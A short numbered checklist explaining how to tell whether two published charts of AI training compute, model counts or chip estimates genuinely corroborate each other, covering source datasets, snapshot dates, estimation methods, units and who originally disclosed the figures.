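1. **Dataset.** Follow the source line under each chart back to whoever compiled the numbers. If both lead to the same database, their agreement shows only that the publishers copied it correctly.
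2. **Snapshot date.** Find out when each publisher downloaded the data. The AI Index's count of notable models for 2024 rose from 61 to 98 between editions, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) covers 45 frontier models in one version and 41 in another. Compare charts only after matching the dates.
3. **Estimation method.** If the datasets differ, look for shared rules, such as a utilization of 30 to 50 percent or curves fitted to the same benchmark scores.
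4. **Unit.** Check whether both charts count a multiply-add as two operations, include the same stages of training and define H100-equivalents in the same way. Convert the numbers before deciding whether they agree.
5. **Upstream disclosure.** Ask who first supplied the information. OpenAI's power capacity and its cloud spending lead to similar estimates of its chips by different methods, but both numbers come from OpenAI. Their agreement would not reveal an overstatement that affected both.
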